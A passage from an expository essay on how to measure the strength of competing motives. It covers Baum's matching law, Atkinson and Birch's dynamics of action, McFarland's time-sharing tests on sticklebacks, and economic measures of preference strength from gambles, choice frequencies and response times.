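Here *x* measures the event, for instance how many times food arrives per minute. The coefficient *c* scales the weight, and the exponent *s* determines how steeply the weight rises with *x*.

When the same food induces two activities, both weights rise as food becomes more frequent, but the weight with the larger exponent rises faster. Baum says that the activity whose weight rises faster "dominates" the other. That activity need not take more time at first, so dominance in his sense differs from behavioural dominance.

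Baum's clearest example is an experiment by Flory, who gave a pigeon bits of food at intervals beside a stuffed pigeon, which the live bird attacked. At low rates of food, more food meant more attacks, and Baum argues that the food was then inducing the bird's activities too weakly for them to compete. Once food arrived at least once every two minutes, however, attacks declined as the rate of food rose. Baum fitted an exponent of 1.340 to attacking and 2.46 to the bird's other food-induced activities, such as pecking at things and approaching the hopper.

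Suppose that the two weights are equal when food comes once every two minutes, and ignore everything else the bird does. Attacking then gets half the time. If food comes twice as often, these exponents raise the weight of attacking about 2.5 times and that of the other activities about 5.5 times, so the share of attacking falls to about 32 per cent. After another doubling it is about 17 per cent. An observer who identified strength with the share of time would conclude that the bird was becoming less aggressive. On Baum's account, food was inducing attack more strongly than before, but the other activities even more strongly. Baum estimated the exponents from the same attack counts that they describe, so the fit shows only that this account is possible. Someone who measured the pigeon's inclination to attack in another way might still disagree with it.

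Two motives can also affect a single activity, as when a lever produces both food and electric shock. Baum treats the activities that shock induces as taking time away from pressing, so he subtracts their weight from the weight of pressing. He tested this on data from one rat in an experiment by Deluty, in which both levers produced both outcomes. With only two constants left to fit, one for shock and one for a preference between the levers, the equation predicted the ratio of presses almost perfectly but the rate of pressing on each lever only moderately well. Baum could find no suitable data for the simpler case of a single lever.

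### Law and bookkeeping

Baum calls the law of allocation "necessarily true", but we may learn little from it for that reason, since we can choose weights that make the equation fit whatever an animal does. For the grazing animal on the plain, weights of 54 for grazing and 1 for drinking would fit. These weights only restate how the animal spent its time, so it would be circular to explain its long hours of grazing by the large weight for grazing. In 2012 Baum accepted that the general matching equation might be a tautology, but called it a useful one because it gives researchers a framework for thinking about behaviour.

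The power function makes the framework testable because it ties the weights to the rate of food, which the experimenter can set without looking at how the animal spends its time. We learn something about the animal if one pair of constants fits many different rates, but if every new condition needs new constants, we have only redescribed how the animal spent its time.

In his test, Baum keeps the total of all the weights constant by fixing the overall rate of food and varying how much of it a pigeon earns by pecking and how much arrives free. The rate of pecking should then be a simple power function of the rate of earned food, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Baum reports a pigeon and a rat whose results fitted such a line. The rat also visited the food hopper less as it pressed the lever more, which he counts as further confirmation that the activities compete. This is weaker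 evidence, because spending more time pressing necessarily leaves less time for other activities.

Another of Baum's checks uses data from a pigeon pecking at two keys. The exponents for the separate keys were 0.72 and 0.91, and the exponent for the ratio between them was 0.82, close to their average. All three exponents come from the same pecks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The power functions were also clear only at the highest overall rate of food. Fixing the constants in one experiment and using them to predict the results of another would be more convincing, as would comparing the weights with a separate measure. *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* proposes one such measure, treating preference and resistance to change as two ways of measuring the same thing.

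Adding a third activity can change the ratio of time an agent spends on the first two, which would not happen if each activity had a fixed weight. Prelec and Herrnstein (1978), in *Feedback Functions for Reinforcement*, found such a change when they tested pigeons with two and with three alternatives, and they could roughly account for it without giving up the matching law. How a bird divides its pecks affects how much food it gets from each source, which in turn affects how it divides its pecks. A third source changes both. So even if matching holds perfectly, we can't assume that the ratio of time between two activities will stay the same when the agent has more options.

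Baum's power function also makes it hard to measure the strength of a motive. In the function, *x* describes what happens to the animal, such as how often food comes, so the animal's hunger can appear only in the constants. Baum allows the exponent to vary with the animal's physiological state, but his chapter gives no rule for how it varies. Without such a rule, we can't tell whether a large competitive weight reflects hunger or frequent food.

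### Matching and maximising

Whether an activity's share of time measures its strength also depends on why animals divide their time as they do. They may match their time to reward because each activity attracts them in proportion to the reward it has brought. Or they may look for the division of time that brings the most reward overall, which sometimes results in matching. In the second case, an activity's share depends on its place in the best overall plan, and an activity that strongly attracts the animal may get very little time.

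Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, illustrates this with a choice that a subject makes over and over for money. Option A pays with a probability of 0.03 every time. For option B, there is a 0.02 chance on each trial that a reward becomes available, and it then waits until the subject next chooses B. The longer the subject leaves B alone, the more likely it is to pay. Prelec compares three rules:

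| Rule | Rewards per 100 trials | Share of choices given to B |
|---|---|---|
| Earn as much as possible overall | 4.55 | 8 per cent |
| Always take the option more likely to pay now | 3.48 | 50 per cent |
| Match, so that both pay equally often per choice | 3.00 | about 66 per cent |

The first rule means choosing A twelve times and then B once. Many patterns would satisfy the matching rule, so the last share is an estimate for a subject who matches by mixing choices at random. All three subjects face the same options and could want money equally, yet B's share of their choices ranges from 8 to 66 per cent.

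Prelec compares this to having lunch every day at a restaurant with only two dishes. One is ordinary, and its appeal stays about the same however often a diner eats it. The other is more exotic, and she enjoys it fully only if she seldom has it. If she wants the most pleasure from her lunches over a year, she will usually eat the ordinary dish. This doesn't show that she likes it more, or that she would choose it today if she hadn't had the other for a month.

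We cannot tell from the classic experiments whether pigeons match or maximise. *The active time model of concurrent choice* notes that with two variable-interval schedules, the division of behaviour that matches also earns the most. Experimenters therefore pair a variable-interval schedule with a ratio schedule. Baum's chapter describes pigeons that kept visiting a lean ratio schedule even though time spent there could only reduce their total food, which counts against maximising. But rats in a similar experiment moved towards a pattern that might be optimal, staying mostly on the ratio side and briefly checking the other.

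Defenders of maximising answered Prelec with new evidence in 1983. Prelec replied in *The Empirical Claims of Maximization Theory* (1983) that the evidence favoured neither side. The argument has continued since. *Matching provides efficient decisions* (2024) describes matching as common but generally suboptimal, and says it has been unclear why agents do it so often.

The dispute has lasted partly because the claim that agents maximise can be as hard to refute as the law of allocation. Herrnstein, in *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), observes that economists infer utility, the quantity an agent is supposed to maximise, from the agent's own choices. If a pigeon spends time on the leaner side, a defender of maximising can say that it gets some utility from the variety. Herrnstein thought that agents shift their behaviour until every activity they keep up gives the same average return. If he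 is right, shares of time show how much reward each activity has been bringing in, which is different from how strongly the agent wants the reward.

Gallistel, in *Deconstructing the Law of Effect*, questions whether rewards strengthen behaviour. Animals may instead apply a fixed policy to what they learn about the income from each option. If rewards do strengthen behaviour, an animal must find the right division of its time by trial and error, so it should adjust slowly when the schedules change. An animal that acts on information can adjust as abruptly as the schedules do. If a pigeon moves most of its pecking to the other key soon after the rates of food reverse, it may simply have learned which key now gives more food, with no change in its hunger.

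## The view that time shares come from a contest in which one motive wins at a time

The matching law describes how an animal divides its time over a whole session, but at any moment a pigeon is pecking at one key or the other. In *The Dynamics of Action* (1970), the psychologists John Atkinson and David Birch tried to explain what an agent does from one moment to the next. They supposed that all its motives vary in strength at the same time, that the strongest at each moment controls what it does, and that acting on a motive weakens it until another is stronger. An activity's share of time is then the fraction of the session during which its motive was the strongest.

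Atkinson and Birch called the strength of a motive at a given moment an action tendency. They thought that a tendency has inertia, like a moving body. It stays constant until the agent acts on it or something strengthens it, so a woman called away from a half-finished crossword should still want to finish it when she gets back.

### Instigation, consummation and switching

Revelle and Condon, in *A model for personality at three levels*, explain the theory with the example of a pizza. The look and smell of the pizza are an instigating force, *F*, which raises the tendency to eat it, *T*. Eating lowers the tendency again, which the theory calls consummation. How fast it does so depends on how strong the tendency is and on a constant *c*, which is larger for chocolate cake than for peanuts. In each unit of time, *T* changes by

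*F* while the agent is doing something else

*F* − *cT* while the agent is acting on it

A tendency that the agent does not act on therefore grows at a constant rate for as long as the force lasts. Once the agent acts on it, it moves towards the level at which the gain equals the loss, which is *T* = *F* / *c*. If *F* is 6 and *c* is 0.3, the tendency to eat in someone who did nothing else would settle at 20 rather than fall to zero, because the food keeps stimulating her. This does not require a set target like the one a thermostat provides for a heating system.

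The last rule is that the agent acts on whichever tendency is largest. Suppose a woman at a party can either eat or talk. For eating, *F* is 6 and *c* is 0.3. For talking, *F* is 2 and *c* is 0.1. Her tendency to eat starts at 44 and her tendency to talk at 40, so she eats. If we treat each minute as a single step, the tendency to eat changes by 6 − 0.3 × 44, or −7.2, and falls to 36.8. The tendency to talk rises to 42, so she starts talking. A minute later the tendency to eat is back up to 42.8 and the tendency to talk has fallen to 39.8, so she goes back to eating. Nothing in the room has changed, so no new stimulus explains either switch.

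### What a share of time is made of

If she goes on like this all evening, neither tendency can keep growing, because she would act on it once it became the larger. Over the long run, then, what each tendency gains must equal what it loses. The tendency for activity 1 gains *F*₁ in every unit of time but loses *c*₁*T*₁ only during the share of time *p*₁ that she spends on that activity, so

*F*₁ = *p*₁ × *c*₁ × *T*₁

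The same goes for activity 2. If she switches often, the two tendencies stay close to a common level, which we can call *T*. Then *p*₁ = *F*₁ / (*c*₁*T*) and *p*₂ = *F*₂ / (*c*₂*T*). The two shares add up to 1, so *T* must equal *F*₁/*c*₁ + *F*₂/*c*₂, and

*p*₁ = (*F*₁/*c*₁) / (*F*₁/*c*₁ + *F*₂/*c*₂)

*F*/*c* is 20 for both eating (6 / 0.3) and talking (2 / 0.1), so she spends half her time on each, although the force behind eating is three times as large. At the common level of 40, her tendency to eat falls by 6 for each minute she eats and rises by 6 for each minute she talks, while her tendency to talk rises by 2 for each minute she eats and falls by 2 for each minute she talks.

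Suppose the host replaces the pizza with something that attracts her just as much but satisfies her more slowly, so that *c* for eating drops to 0.1. *F*/*c* for eating is now 60, and its share is 60 / 80, or three quarters. At the new common level of 80, a minute of eating lowers the tendency to eat by only 2, but a minute of talking still raises it by 6, so she eats for three minutes for every minute she talks. Someone timing her would see her spend much more time eating and might wrongly conclude that she was hungrier or liked the new food better.

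If the theory is right, an activity's share of time depends on both the force behind it and how quickly it satisfies the agent. The formula has the same form as Baum's law of allocation, with *F*/*c* in place of an activity's competitive weight. This gives the weight a meaning, but we cannot recover the force from the weight without knowing *c*. The force itself depends partly on the situation. Revelle's lecture slides for *Psychology 371* (2019) describe it as depending on both the stimulation in the situation and the individual's sensitivity to it, so a strong smell can make up for a weak appetite.

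Newts are a real example of one activity taking more time because of a change in another. They mate under water but must surface to breathe. Revelle and Condon cite work by Halliday in which newts mated for longer at a stretch when the air above the water contained more oxygen, presumably because each breath lasted them longer. We do not need to suppose that their sexual motive had become stronger.

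### Inhibition and delay

Agents also have motives for not doing things. Atkinson and Birch called these negaction tendencies and treated them in almost the same way as tendencies to act. An inhibitory force *I* raises the negaction tendency *N*, and resistance lowers it at the rate *rN*. Consummation happens only while the agent is acting, but resistance goes on all the time, because holding back always takes effort. *N* therefore levels off at *I* / *r* even if the agent never begins the activity. The tendency to act, *T*, has no such limit until the agent acts on it. The difference *T* − *N* competes with other tendencies, so *T* eventually grows large enough to prevail, and a steady inhibitory force delays an activity without preventing it.

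Suppose the woman has her pizza back (*F* = 6, *c* = 0.3) but is embarrassed to eat in front of strangers. If *I* is 3 and *r* is 0.1, *N* settles at 30, and she eats only when her tendency to eat exceeds her tendency to talk by more than 30. In the long run, the tendencies now balance at about 60 for eating and 30 for talking. At 60, the tendency to eat falls by 12 during a minute of eating and rises by 6 during a minute of talking, so she eats for a third of the time instead of half. Embarrassment has reduced how much she eats but raised her tendency to eat from 40 to 60. An observer who measured the tendency by its share of time would wrongly conclude that it had fallen.

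Revelle and Condon call such tendencies "bottled up". In their example, a fierce teacher enforces absolute silence in an elementary school classroom, and there is chaos when she leaves the room. A less strict teacher has a noisier class, but not much changes when he leaves. Someone who compared the two classes only while the teachers were present might conclude that the silent children had little wish to talk.

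### Tests and simulations

Most applications of the theory concerned Atkinson's main subject, achievement motivation, which is the wish to succeed at something difficult. An experiment by Feather (1961) on persistence after failure helped inspire the theory. As Revelle's slides summarise it, people failed at a task after Feather had told them that it was either fairly easy, with a 70 per cent chance of success, or very hard, with a 5 per cent chance. Among those whose need for achievement was greater than their fear of failure, 75 per cent persisted at the supposedly easy task and 22 per cent at the hard one. Among those whose fear of failure was greater, 33 per cent persisted at the easy task and 75 per cent at the hard one. Revelle concludes that persistence depends on how hard people think the task is and also on what else they could be doing. We should expect this if people leave a task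 when another tendency becomes stronger than the tendency to continue, and it makes persistence a poor measure of any single motive.

In 1976 Revelle and Michaels used the idea of inertia to reconcile two theories of effort. Atkinson had earlier proposed that people try hardest when they have an even chance of success, while the psychologist Edwin Locke held that harder tasks make them try harder. Revelle and Michaels suggested that success uses up the motivation to succeed, but after a failure that motivation carries over to the next attempt. In Atkinson's model, effort is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. Effort starts at 0.25 on a task with an even chance of success and at 0.09 on one with a 1 in 10 chance. If all the motivation carries over, effort on the harder task is 0.18 after one failure and 0.27 after two, which is more than on the first attempt at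 the easier task. So Atkinson could be right about single attempts and Locke about repeated ones.

This reconciles results that psychologists already had, which is easier than predicting new ones. But the idea also predicts, as simple theories of reinforcement do not, that effort should fall immediately after a success and rise after a failure, even though success makes people more likely to take up the activity in the long run. Anyone measuring a person's effort should therefore find out whether she has just succeeded at something similar.

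Atkinson also used computer simulations to defend a method of measuring motives in which people make up stories about a series of pictures. Critics had called the results unreliable because someone might write at length about achievement for one picture and hardly mention it for the next. In the simulations, the differences in motive strength that the experimenters had put in could be recovered from the total time each simulated person spent imagining achievement, even when there was little consistency from picture to picture. This supports measuring motives by time, provided we add up enough of it. But the formula for shares implies that the method would fail if more strongly motivated people were also more quickly satisfied.

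Simulations show only what follows from a theory, and few researchers compared the results with what people actually do. Revelle and Condon mention a study of achievement by Blankenship (1987) as an important exception. They think the theory came too early, when hardly any psychologists were prepared to work with differential equations. The formula for shares follows from Atkinson and Birch's assumptions, but it has far less experimental support than the matching law.

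### Cues, tendencies and actions

The one-minute steps in the party example hide a flaw in the original theory. With shorter steps, the woman would switch more often, because her tendency to eat would fall below her tendency to talk as soon as she began to eat. With no steps at all, she would switch back and forth endlessly, which Revelle and Condon call "chatter". Atkinson and Birch prevented this by adding lags, so that the first bite of a pizza does not immediately begin to satisfy the desire for it. They also needed a separate mechanism to find the largest tendency and turn it into action.

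Revelle proposed a new version in 1986 that does without either addition. It distinguishes the tendency to do something from the action itself, and gives both of them inertia. In the cues-tendencies-action model, cues in the environment strengthen tendencies, tendencies strengthen actions, and actions weaken the tendencies behind them. Actions that the agent cannot perform together also weaken one another. The two equations are

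d*t* = *Sc* − *Ca*

d*a* = *Et* − *Ia*

*c* stands for the cues, *t* for the tendencies and *a* for the strength of the actions. *S* is how strongly cues stimulate tendencies, *C* is how far actions satisfy them, *E* is how strongly tendencies excite actions, and *I* is how far actions inhibit themselves and each other. With several activities, *S*, *C*, *E* and *I* are each a table of numbers, so one action can partly satisfy the tendency behind another. Since an action takes time to build up and die away, the agent does not switch at every small change in its tendencies. An action that becomes strong enough suppresses its rivals, so no separate mechanism has to choose the winner.

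An observer can also mistake the strength of an action for the strength of the tendency behind it. Revelle and Condon simulated three activities that an agent could do at the same time. One had a cue strength of 4, a consummation value of 0.05 and a self-inhibition value of 0.09. For another, these values were 2, 0.02 and 0.05. If the remaining constants in the equations are 1, the first activity's tendency settles at 7.2 and its action at 80, while the second's settle at 5 and 100. The first activity has the stronger tendency but the weaker action, even though nothing is competing with it.

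When activities are incompatible, their tendencies rise together but the agent carries out the actions one at a time. *Cues, Tendencies and Actions* (Revelle, 2008) describes a simulation in which an activity with a cue strength of 2 lasted longer, once begun, than one with a cue strength of 4, because its consummation value was 0.01 instead of 0.04. While an activity was waiting its turn, its tendency grew at a rate that depended directly on the strength of its cue, which affected how soon the agent began it. If agents work like this, the delay before an activity starts is better evidence of the force behind it than how long it lasts.

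The dependence on satiation remains in the new model. If a tendency neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, stimulation and satisfaction must balance, so the average strength of the action over the whole period must equal *Sc* / *C*. In Revelle's simulation, with *S* equal to 1, that is 100 for the activity with the stronger cue and 200 for the other. But this average combines how long the agent acts with how vigorously, so two people could satisfy equal tendencies to eat in ten minutes and in an hour. The program for the model, which Revelle documents in *cta {psych}*, separately reports the time spent on each activity, its frequency, and the average strengths of the tendency and the action. A researcher can therefore check which of these best recovers the strengths set in the simulation, which nobody can do with a real animal.

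### Interrupting an animal

Ethologists, who study animal behavior, also wanted to know what makes an animal switch from one activity to another. In the 1970s David McFarland argued that sometimes the first activity pauses, leaving time for another, and then resumes, without a second motive having overtaken the first. He called this time-sharing, and called the activity that controls the timing dominant. The dominant activity need not take up more time than the other. A bird could feed for three minutes in every ten and preen for the other seven, and feeding would still be dominant if it controlled when each bout of preening began and ended.

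McFarland tested for dominance by interrupting the animal. Suppose a thirsty bird would drink for four minutes before returning to its food, but we stop it after one minute and hold it back for two. If feeding sets the timing, the bird should drink for one more minute and then return to its food on schedule. If it was drinking only because its thirst exceeded its hunger, we might expect three more minutes of drinking, since the interruption did not reduce its thirst. If we interrupted the dominant activity instead, the animal should complete it later.

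Experimenters have applied the test to male sticklebacks, small fish that build and guard nests. The fish had to leave the nest at one end of a tank to feed at the other, and the experimenters trapped them in a middle compartment for varying lengths of time as they crossed. Most of the males were nest-dominant. After a longer delay they were more likely to turn round, but only if they had been heading towards the subdominant activity. This fits time-sharing, since the delay would have used up the period set aside for feeding. Males were more likely to be food-dominant if they had gone without food for longer, and more likely to be nest-dominant if they had just seen a sexually mature stickleback.

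But a plain contest between tendencies can produce the same result. Suppose that when the fish is not acting on them, the tendency to return to the nest grows by 6 a minute and the tendency to feed by 2. The fish sets off to feed when the feeding tendency is ahead by 4. In the middle compartment it can do neither, so the nest tendency gains 4 a minute on the feeding tendency and takes the lead after one minute. If we release the fish after that, it turns back. If it had been heading for the nest, the delay would only have increased the nest tendency's lead. On this explanation, the test shows which tendency grows faster, and neither activity controls the timing of the other. The result could still help someone measure motives. With the original figures from the party, it would show that eating had the greater force, although eating and talking took equal time.

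Theorists have built several detailed models in which motives compete. In Houston and Sumida's model, beginning an activity strengthens the motivation to continue it. In Ludlow's earlier model, the current activity suppresses the others until one becomes strong enough to replace it. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, note that both models explain what animals do after interruptions of different lengths, and that it is hard to tell them apart from behaviour alone.

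Marshall and colleagues asked which mechanism would serve an animal best. They simulated an animal that needed food and water from two different places and could take in neither while moving between them. When travel took no time, the animal could act on its stronger motivation at each moment. When travel took time, it did better if each motivation suppressed the other, because it then switched less often. Its visits also became irregular in length. A long visit to the water may therefore partly reflect how far away the food is, so we cannot judge the strength of thirst from the length of the visit unless the distance stays the same.

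A more basic criticism of the interruption test is that the animals may not be following either pattern. In *Motivational Models of Courtship in Male Threespine Sticklebacks (Gasterosteus Aculeatus)*, Crawford and Colgan (1989) re-examined the earlier experiments and found problems with the theory and methods behind them. They then ran a modified version with 18 males that alternated between courting and tending a nest, varying whether the males could see one female or three and whether the nests contained eggs. They judged dominance from visits that the fish broke off early and from how much visit lengths varied. They found little support for competition, and in 33 of 36 sessions the evidence either failed to support time-sharing or contradicted it. The other three sessions may have been artefacts of how they assessed dominance.

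For those 33 sessions Crawford and Colgan accepted a model in which the fish switch at random, but only because the alternatives had failed. A more sensitive test might still find a pattern. Even so, random switching could produce a stable division of time. If a male has a 1 in 10 chance of leaving the female in any given minute and a 3 in 10 chance of leaving the nest, he will spend an average of ten minutes with her and three and a third at the nest. Courtship then takes three quarters of his time. Eating took the same share at the party once the food satisfied the woman more slowly, but the male's time can divide this way without either motive ever overtaking the other.

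## The view that the stronger motive is the one that wins a choice

When an animal divides an hour between two activities, it is hard to say which motive prevailed at a given moment. An experimenter can simplify this by letting the animal take only one of two options. If each option serves a single motive, she can count the motive behind the chosen option as the stronger. Economists have an exact theory of such choices, but it describes preferences among options without specifying the motives behind them.

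### Preference defined by choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to start consumer theory afresh by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Economists had largely stopped trying to measure pleasure, but they still thought of preferences as evaluations in people's minds. Samuelson wanted to define preferences by choices, without reference to the mind. A preference inferred from choices or defined by them is called a revealed preference. In the simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent finds X at least as good as Y if it chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. It strictly prefers X if it also never chooses Y when X is available.

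The definition is useful only if the agent's choices are consistent. Suppose a customer takes tea when a café offers tea and coffee, but takes coffee when it offers tea, coffee and juice. The first choice ranks tea above coffee, but the second reverses that order. The weak axiom of revealed preference rules this out by requiring that an agent that chooses X when Y is available never choose Y and reject X when both are available. If an agent's choices from every possible set of options obey the axiom, we can rank all the options in a single order.

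That order doesn't tell us how much stronger one motive is than another. Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, adapts an old example in which a person always chooses $5 over nothing and always chooses $5,000 over nothing. The two choices look the same, though she surely wants the $5,000 more. If she also chooses between $5 and $5,000, we learn the order of the three amounts, but the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent that order as well as 0, 5 and 5,000 do. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, add that we cannot tell from a single choice how likely the person is to choose the same way again. To measure strength, an experimenter needs more data, which she can get by offering gambles, repeating the choice and counting the results, timing the decision, or raising the price of one option, which is how economists obtain demand curves.

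### Degree from gambles

Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles to measure how much stronger one preference is than another. Suppose a woman would most like to spend the evening at the opera, then at the cinema, and least of all at home. She is indifferent between going to the cinema for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the opera and a 20 per cent chance of staying at home. On a scale from 0 for home to 1 for the opera, the cinema is then at 0.8, so her preference for the cinema over home is four times as strong as her preference for the opera over the cinema. In general, if she is indifferent when the chance of the opera is *p*, the ratio of the cinema–home gap to the opera–cinema gap is *p* / (1 − *p*).

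Critics object that her answer depends on her attitude to risk as well as on how much she wants each evening. Suppose that the cinema really lies at 0.64 on the scale, but that she is cautious and judges a gamble by averaging the square roots of the values. The square root of 0.64 is 0.8, and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best evening also comes to 0.8, so she is indifferent between them. A second woman, who places the cinema at 0.8 and takes a plain average, gives the same answer. But the ratio of the gaps is only about 1.8 for the first woman and 4 for the second. Gerasimou shows that the objection has a long history, and quotes Kenneth Arrow's warning in 1951 that utilities from gambles reflect "the tastes of individuals for gambling".

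Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, mentions the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's reply that these utilities do correspond to happiness once we allow for people's limited ability to notice small differences. A defender could also ask how we know that the cinema "really" lies at 0.64. If gambles are our only measure, we cannot distinguish a cautious woman with a weaker preference from a bolder woman with a stronger one. Some researchers have tried to measure strength without gambles by asking people to compare their own preferences directly, but this relies on self-reports, which Samuelson had hoped to avoid. The mixture of strength and caution is what we need to predict which gambles a woman will take, but it is less useful for predicting how far she would walk in the rain to get to the cinema.

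The method fails if no odds are good enough for the agent. Tomasik considers someone who says he would not accept one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. Let A be eternal bliss, B his life as it is, and C a second of torture. Suppose he would give up B for a gamble between A and C only if the chance of A were at least 99.9 per cent. His preference for B over C is then 999 times as strong as his preference for A over B. If he requires 99.9999 per cent, it is 999,999 times as strong. If he refuses whenever there is any chance of torture, the ratio is greater than any number, and no utilities can represent his choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern excluded such agents by assuming that some odds always suffice. We can still say that he cares more about avoiding torture than about gaining bliss, but not how much more.

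However, the man claims to refuse a second of torture that is certain to happen, which is little evidence of how he treats small risks. If he drives to work, he accepts a tiny chance of a second of agony for a modest benefit, so his preference is finite. Tomasik also treats it as very strong but finite, because the man may be misinformed about torture or may give too little weight to distant pleasures, and because an infinite preference would override everyone else's in a moral calculation. The last reason supports limiting how much his preference should count, but has no bearing on how strong it is.

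### Degree from how often an option wins

Agents often choose differently when they face the same options again. The grazing animal, for example, went to the water on eight mornings out of ten. R. Duncan Luce based a theory of choice on such frequencies in 1959. He assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If an animal takes water four times as often as hay when these are the only options, it should still do so when there is also straw. This assumption can fail. When Prelec and Herrnstein added a third source of food, pigeons changed how they divided their pecks between the first two. Luce derived a formula for the chance of each choice from this assumption and the assumption that every option is sometimes chosen. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had proposed an equivalent formula for pairs of options in 1952.

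Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, write the formula with a separate term for noise, meaning whatever makes the agent choose differently on different occasions. When the agent has no initial bias, the chance of choosing *a* over *b* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*ₐ − *u*ᵦ) / *λ*))

Here *u*ₐ and *u*ᵦ are the utilities of the two options, and *λ* is the amount of noise. If *a* wins 90 per cent of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, and the difference in utility divided by the noise is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. Other win rates convert in the same way:

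| Win rate | Odds | Difference in utility divided by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75 per cent | 3 to 1 | 1.1 |
| 90 per cent | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99 per cent | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |

If water beats hay 90 per cent of the time and hay beats straw 75 per cent of the time, and the noise is the same in both cases, the preference for water over hay is twice as strong as the preference for hay over straw. We can test this by offering a choice between water and straw. The difference in strength between them should be 3.3 times the noise, which gives odds of 27 to 1, so water should win about 96 per cent of the time.

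There is no entry for a win rate of 100 per cent because no finite difference would produce it. If an agent always takes the better option, we can therefore rank the options but can't tell how far apart they are, as with the $5 and the $5,000. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues illustrate this with someone who must choose one of four patterns of black and white squares and receives a euro for each black square in it. With unlimited time, he counts the squares and always takes the best pattern, whether it has six more black squares than the next best or sixty more. If he has time to check only a few squares in each pattern, he sometimes chooses wrongly, but less often when the difference is large, so the frequency of his mistakes gives us information about the size of the difference.

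### Strength and noise

The win rate depends only on the difference in strength divided by the noise. An agent with a difference of 22 and noise of 10 chooses *a* 90 per cent of the time, and so does an agent with a difference of 0.22 and noise of 0.1. The first agent may care much more than the second but be more easily distracted. Even for one agent, the noise can change with the situation. If hurrying an animal doubles its noise, a win rate of 90 per cent falls to 75 per cent, and we might wrongly conclude that it wanted the water less.

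An initial bias also makes choices harder to interpret. A rat may go to the left-hand bowl three times out of four before it has had time to smell either bowl, and nine times out of ten afterwards. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues would measure its preference by the change in the odds, which triple from 3:1 to 9:1, not by the final odds.

Even the order of two options is uncertain if we know nothing about the noise. Suppose a man stays in on six evenings out of ten, when he prefers staying in by 1 unit, and goes out on the other four, when he prefers going out by 3 units. He usually stays in, but on average he prefers going out by (4 × 3 − 6 × 1) / 10, or 0.6 units. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, give a similar example in which someone whose taste for risk varies chooses between 1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of 20. She takes the certain amount 60 per cent of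 the time, although the gamble has the higher average utility. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the noise is symmetrical, so that a momentary preference is as likely to be a given amount above its average as below it. But in the man's case the average may not be what we want. On the behavioural definition of strength, his motive for staying in is stronger because it usually prevails, however much he prefers going out on the other evenings.

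Conclusions about how people choose under risk can depend on assumptions about noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a study by Buschena and Zilberman (2000) that compared expected utility, the theory that people weight each outcome's utility by its probability, with rival theories. When the researchers assumed equal noise in every choice, the data favoured the rivals. When they analysed the same choices but let the noise vary, no rival did better than expected utility.

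Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, assume only that people choose the option they prefer more often when the preference is stronger. They imagine two buyers, one who likes risk and one who dislikes it, choosing among three bonuses: a 10 per cent chance of $100, a 50 per cent chance of $40, and $25 for certain. Both buyers like the certain $25 best and the chance of $100 least. The risk-lover prefers the middle bonus to the worst by 17.1 units and the best to the middle by 1.9. For the cautious buyer, these differences are 1.9 and 1.8. The differences fall in the same order for both buyers, so the rates at which they choose the preferred bonus do too, and we cannot tell from that order alone which buyer likes risk. A researcher who assumes an exact formula linking strength of preference to choice rate may get a precise estimate of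 a buyer's attitude to risk, but the estimate will be only as trustworthy as the formula.

The weaker assumption has better support. In 1951 Mosteller and Nogee offered people bets and took a person to be indifferent to a bet that she accepted about half the time. They estimated her utilities from these bets and then looked at her other choices, where she chose the option with the higher utility more often when the difference in utility was larger. Using other choices matters because if we fit the logistic formula to someone's choices and then plot the same choices against the fitted utilities, we can get a smooth rising curve even if she chose by tossing a coin.

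### Comparing differences without adding them

Gerasimou thinks that both gambles and frequencies commit us to too much precision. If utilities are cardinal, a parent may prefer one school to another exactly 2.3 times as much as she prefers a third to a fourth, and few people can make sense of such a claim about themselves. But she may well be able to say that the first preference is stronger than the second. Gerasimou therefore starts from comparisons between pairs, of the form "I prefer *a* to *b* more than I prefer *c* to *d*", and represents them by a function *s* with three properties:

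- *s*(*a*, *b*) is greater than *s*(*c*, *d*) when the agent prefers *a* to *b* more than *c* to *d*
- *s*(*a*, *b*) = −*s*(*b*, *a*)
- if the agent prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *s*(*a*, *c*) is at least as large as *s*(*a*, *b*) and *s*(*b*, *c*)

Only the order of the function's values matters. Unlike with utilities, the difference between *a* and *c* need not equal the sum of the two smaller differences. Suppose that water beats hay 90 per cent of the time, hay beats straw 75 per cent of the time, and water beats straw 92 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 96. The logistic formula with constant noise is then wrong, but Gerasimou's third condition still holds, because 92 is larger than both 90 and 75.

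Suppose someone ranks four options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* from best to worst, and her preference for *a* over *b* is stronger than her preference for *c* over *d*. If differences in utility measure these strengths, we can add the difference between *b* and *c* to both sides, so she must prefer *a* to *c* more than *b* to *d*. Gerasimou's theory allows the opposite. For five options, leaving out ties, Gerasimou counts 92,160 orderings of the differences that satisfy the theory, of which only 13,680, or about 15 per cent, fit any set of utilities. This count doesn't show whether real agents often have the other orderings, which is an empirical question. If they do, we could know that one motive beats its rival by more than another does, but have no scale for measuring how much more.

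### Response times

People usually take longer to choose between options they like about equally. Konovalov and Krajbich explain this with models in which support for each option builds up unevenly until one is far enough ahead to be chosen. When people like the options almost equally, this takes longer, and they more often choose the one they like less. If Anne and Bob each turn down $25 today for $40 in two weeks, but Anne takes five seconds to decide and Bob takes ten, Anne's preference for waiting is probably stronger.

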